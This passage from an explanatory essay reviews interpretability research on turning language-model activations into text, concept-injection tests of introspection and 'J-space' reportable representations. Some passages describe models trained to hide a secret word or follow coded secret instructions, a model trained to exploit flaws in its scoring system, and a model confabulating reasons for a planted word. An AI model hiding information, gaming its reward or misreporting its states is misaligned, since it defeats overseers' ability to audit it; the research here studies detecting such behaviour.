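Here *h* is the describer's activation, *v* is the recorded vector, and the bars stand for a vector's length. If *v* is (6, 8), which has length 10, and *h* has length 5, the researchers add (3, 4). The describer then writes an answer as it would for any other prompt.

Training uses about a million examples. Some ask about instructions the target model received, such as what tone to adopt, and some are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the describer must predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded ones. The researchers have the text and can check the answers against it, so training mostly rewards the describer for recovering facts about the text, whatever the target model did with it.

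### Where extra detail can come from

Suppose the activations carry only the name "Marilyn Monroe", and a researcher asks the describer what the person looks like. The describer can answer that she has blonde hair and a beauty spot, because it learned this in its own training. Alternatively, the activations may preserve the input so well that the describer can reconstruct the text and answer from it. The researcher already has the text, so she would learn little about the network.

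Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods for both problems. Patchscopes inserts the activation of one token into a model with no extra training, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the describer and gives it the activations of every token. Each question was about a property of something named in the input, such as a country's currency. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question, with no activations. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question.

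| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 38 per cent | 64 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Ministral | 27 per cent | 61 per cent | 68 per cent |

A describer could therefore do well on these questions without revealing anything about the target model beyond its input. In a second test, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activations and had an ordinary model answer from the reconstruction. This method did at least as well as LIT on four of the six kinds of question. The result shows that the activations contain enough of the text for LIT to work by reconstructing it, though it doesn't prove that LIT does so.

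They then trained target models on biographies of fictional people. In one version, each person's tastes and nationality fitted her name, and LIT named the right country 72 per cent of the time. When they shuffled these facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3 per cent. In a third version they invented the names and the facts, and both methods scored zero on every kind of question, although the target model had learned the answers.

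In the more worrying reverse experiment, the describer had learned the invented biographies and the target model had not, so a faithful description would have contained none of those facts. LIT still gave the biographies' answers to 12 to 45 per cent of questions, depending on the type of question. Some of these may have been correct guesses from a short list of possible answers, but the target model had never encountered that list either.

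The zero scores are harder to interpret. The target may have stored a person's favourite food in its weights but not in the activations that the researchers recorded. For a larger set of invented people, a linear probe trained on the target's activations answered only 18 to 38 per cent of questions correctly, with at most ten possible answers to each, so the activations may have contained little for a describer to find. The models were also fairly small, with about eight billion parameters.

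### Secrets the describer had not learned

A better test uses information that is in neither the text nor the describer's training. Karvonen and colleagues took 20 versions of one model, each trained to give hints about a different secret word without ever writing it. They had trained their describer only on the original model, and the text did not contain the secret word. The describer named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals.

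In another test, a model followed secret instructions written in a simple code. The describer identified the instructions 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method of that kind. This is weaker evidence, because the instructions were in the input, and a describer that recovered the coded text might have been able to decode it.

The result with secret words shows that a description can contain information about a network's state. But the describer was wrong roughly four times out of five, and a wrong answer can look just like a right one. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists reconstruction of the surrounding text as one reason such describers are hard to evaluate. It proposes training them on better conversations and on activations from several layers and positions at once.

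### From activations to text and back again

A question can also suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether a model took the user to be Russian, the describer can find reasons to agree. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids this problem by using no questions. One copy of the target model turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text. A second copy tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both copies when the recovered activation is close to the original.

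The measure of success is the share of variation explained, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations. Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect recovery scores 1. If the variance is 10 and the average squared error is 3, the score is 0.7. The describers scored 0.6 to 0.8.

A high score shows that the description carries a good deal of information about the activation, but not that every sentence in it is true. For example, the description for a passage about Korean historical records included a false claim that the passage mentioned a particular chronicle. The wrong title could still help the second copy recover the activation, because it points to the right subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. Deleting false claims related to the passage harmed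 recovery more than deleting unrelated false claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even as recovery improved.

The describer might have used its sentences as a private code whose meaning no reader could see. To check this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

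They also edited the descriptions to try to change the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, received the line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The description of its activation at the end of the line repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. It also quoted lines of verse and a request for help with a poem, none of which were in the prompt. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as expected about half the time. The rabbit in the description therefore matched something the model used, but the experiment doesn't show the same for the invented verses.

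In another trial, AI agents used the describer to investigate a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. With it, the agents could find the cause of the model's odd behaviour without searching its training data. However, the describer had started as a copy of that model, so its weights held the same information. This helps an investigator who wants to uncover that information by any means, but it weakens the descriptions as evidence about a particular activation because, as Li and colleagues pointed out, they might draw on the describer's own weights instead. Describers trained on a later layer also started as copies of the model, but their descriptions did not mention flaws in the scoring system as such, which suggests that the activations did matter.

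### Planting a concept

A model's account of its own states is hard to check because its training data are full of people describing their thoughts, and it can imitate them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey planted a concept in a model's activations so that he would know the correct answer. He first recorded the model's activations when it was asked to talk about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that stood for the concept. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added the pattern on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

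In trials using 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the right concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength of injection. Anthropic's released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, but some unreleased versions, trained to avoid refusing requests, raised many. Models trained only to predict text also tended to raise false alarms, and none made more correct identifications than false alarms.

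A hundred trials are too few to show that false alarms never happen. If the true rate were 3 per cent, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none. If someone planted concepts in 10 of 1,000 conversations, a model that detects 20 per cent of them would report two. With a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, it would also report about 30 concepts that nobody had planted, so most of its reports would be wrong.

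Lindsey found that the same patterns did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions, which suggests that the injection did not simply make the model more likely to answer yes. When the prompt also let the model choose a concept to talk about if it detected nothing, it could mention the planted word without claiming to detect a thought. It still succeeded on 18 per cent of trials, so the chance to mention the word does not seem to explain all its claims of detection. The model did much worse without an explanation of the procedure. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it gave answers that suggested real detection on 2 of 50 trials.

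Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, again found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Detection was best when the model was in its usual role of assistant, which suggests that the ability depends largely on the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent replication.

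Critics can object that detecting an artificial disturbance is not the same as introspection, since a smoke alarm responds to smoke but has no general access to its own workings. An alarm cannot name the concept, as the model does, but naming it still does not show that the model can report states that arise in the usual way.

A correct detection supports only part of a model's report. In one example, the model identified a planted pattern as something to do with loudness or shouting, and added that it seemed "overly intense" and stood out unnaturally. Lindsey warns that such additions may be embellishments, because the experiment checked only whether the model detected the pattern and named the right concept.

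In a related experiment, he forced the model to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether the answer was intentional. Normally the model said it was an accident. If he had planted "bread" in its activations before the forced answer, it sometimes accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for choosing it. Its reply depended on a real internal state, but the reason it gave did not describe how the word had got there.

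### What a model can put into words

Lindsey's experiments do not show which of a model's ordinary states it can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states that make a model more likely to use a given word, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_layer

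The average Jacobian measures how much the activations at the final layer change when those at an earlier layer change slightly, averaged over positions in a thousand texts. Combined with the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for tokens, it gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at the earlier layer. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the patterns that can be made by combining a few of these directions.

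They then divided the patterns that stand for concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside contained only about 6 to 7 per cent of a pattern's variance, but it had most of the influence on the model's reports. In one experiment, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When they replaced only the J-space part of the pattern for its choice with that of an alternative, the alternative was among the model's five most likely answers on 59 per cent of trials. When they replaced the other part instead, adjusted to the same strength, this happened on 5 per cent. At any point in a text, about 25 of the word directions were active, and together they accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

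A model's reports about a text may also differ from the information it uses to process the text. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-space directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then answered that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so its answer was misleading about the information that controlled its writing.

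Asking a model a question can change what is in its J-space. When a model continued a text with lines of a fixed length, it broke them in about the right places, although no number appeared in the J-space. Numbers did appear there when the researchers asked how long a line was. A person who questions a model about its states may therefore cause what they find, just as someone who opens a refrigerator to see whether the light is on turns it on.

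The experiments also give some evidence about states that the researchers did not inject. Without injecting anything, they began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected an injected thought. The model's most likely next word was "elephant", which had been prominent in the J-space while the model processed the question. The claim about an injection was false, but the word may have come from a real internal state.

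Gurnee and colleagues describe the method behind these figures as approximate. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that have their own single token, so it could miss reportable states that need several words. The work did get some outside scrutiny, and Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report was still changing in May and June, partly in response to their questions.

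### A model that describes an inner scene

Suppose someone asks a language model to imagine the visitor's room and describe what it pictures. It writes that hundreds of Marilyns cover the wall, that their lipstick is slightly smudged, and that one portrait near the window has faded. The lipstick could come from what the model learned about pictures of Monroe. The model may have added the faded portrait, like the mug with the chipped handle, only as it wrote. Before it started writing, its state may have contained little more than "Marilyn", "wallpaper" and "many".

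That is only one possibility, and the report is not evidence against a richer state. The limit of about 25 active directions applies to contents the model is ready to put into words, and most of the variation in its activations lies outside those contents. A short or vague report would not show that the state was sparse either, because Opus 4.1 failed to report about four in five planted concepts even under the best conditions.

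To find out whether the model had represented the faded portrait in advance, a researcher would have to look for it before the model mentioned it. She could search the activations at the start of the description for a pattern that corresponds to the portrait's position, then change that pattern from "near the window" to "near the door". If the model then described a faded portrait near the door and kept the rest of the scene the same, it had represented that detail in advance. If the description did not change, the model might have added the detail as it wrote, or she might have altered the wrong part of the network.

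None of this shows whether the model is conscious. Gurnee and colleagues found that when they suppressed the strongest J-space directions in some of the layers, a model's accounts of its own experience became detached and mechanical but stayed coherent. The same thing happened when the model described the feelings of a person opening a letter from someone she had not heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, whether the model's own or someone else's. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience, and *J-Space*, a tutorial that reproduces a small part of the work on an open model, concludes that the findings don't settle the question.

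If every detail of a model's report depended on a matching internal state, the model would have access to those states, but that would not settle whether being in them felt like anything. An invented detail does not show that there is no experience either, because the people who reported ordinary letters where the display had contained altered ones were wrong about what they had seen but certainly conscious.
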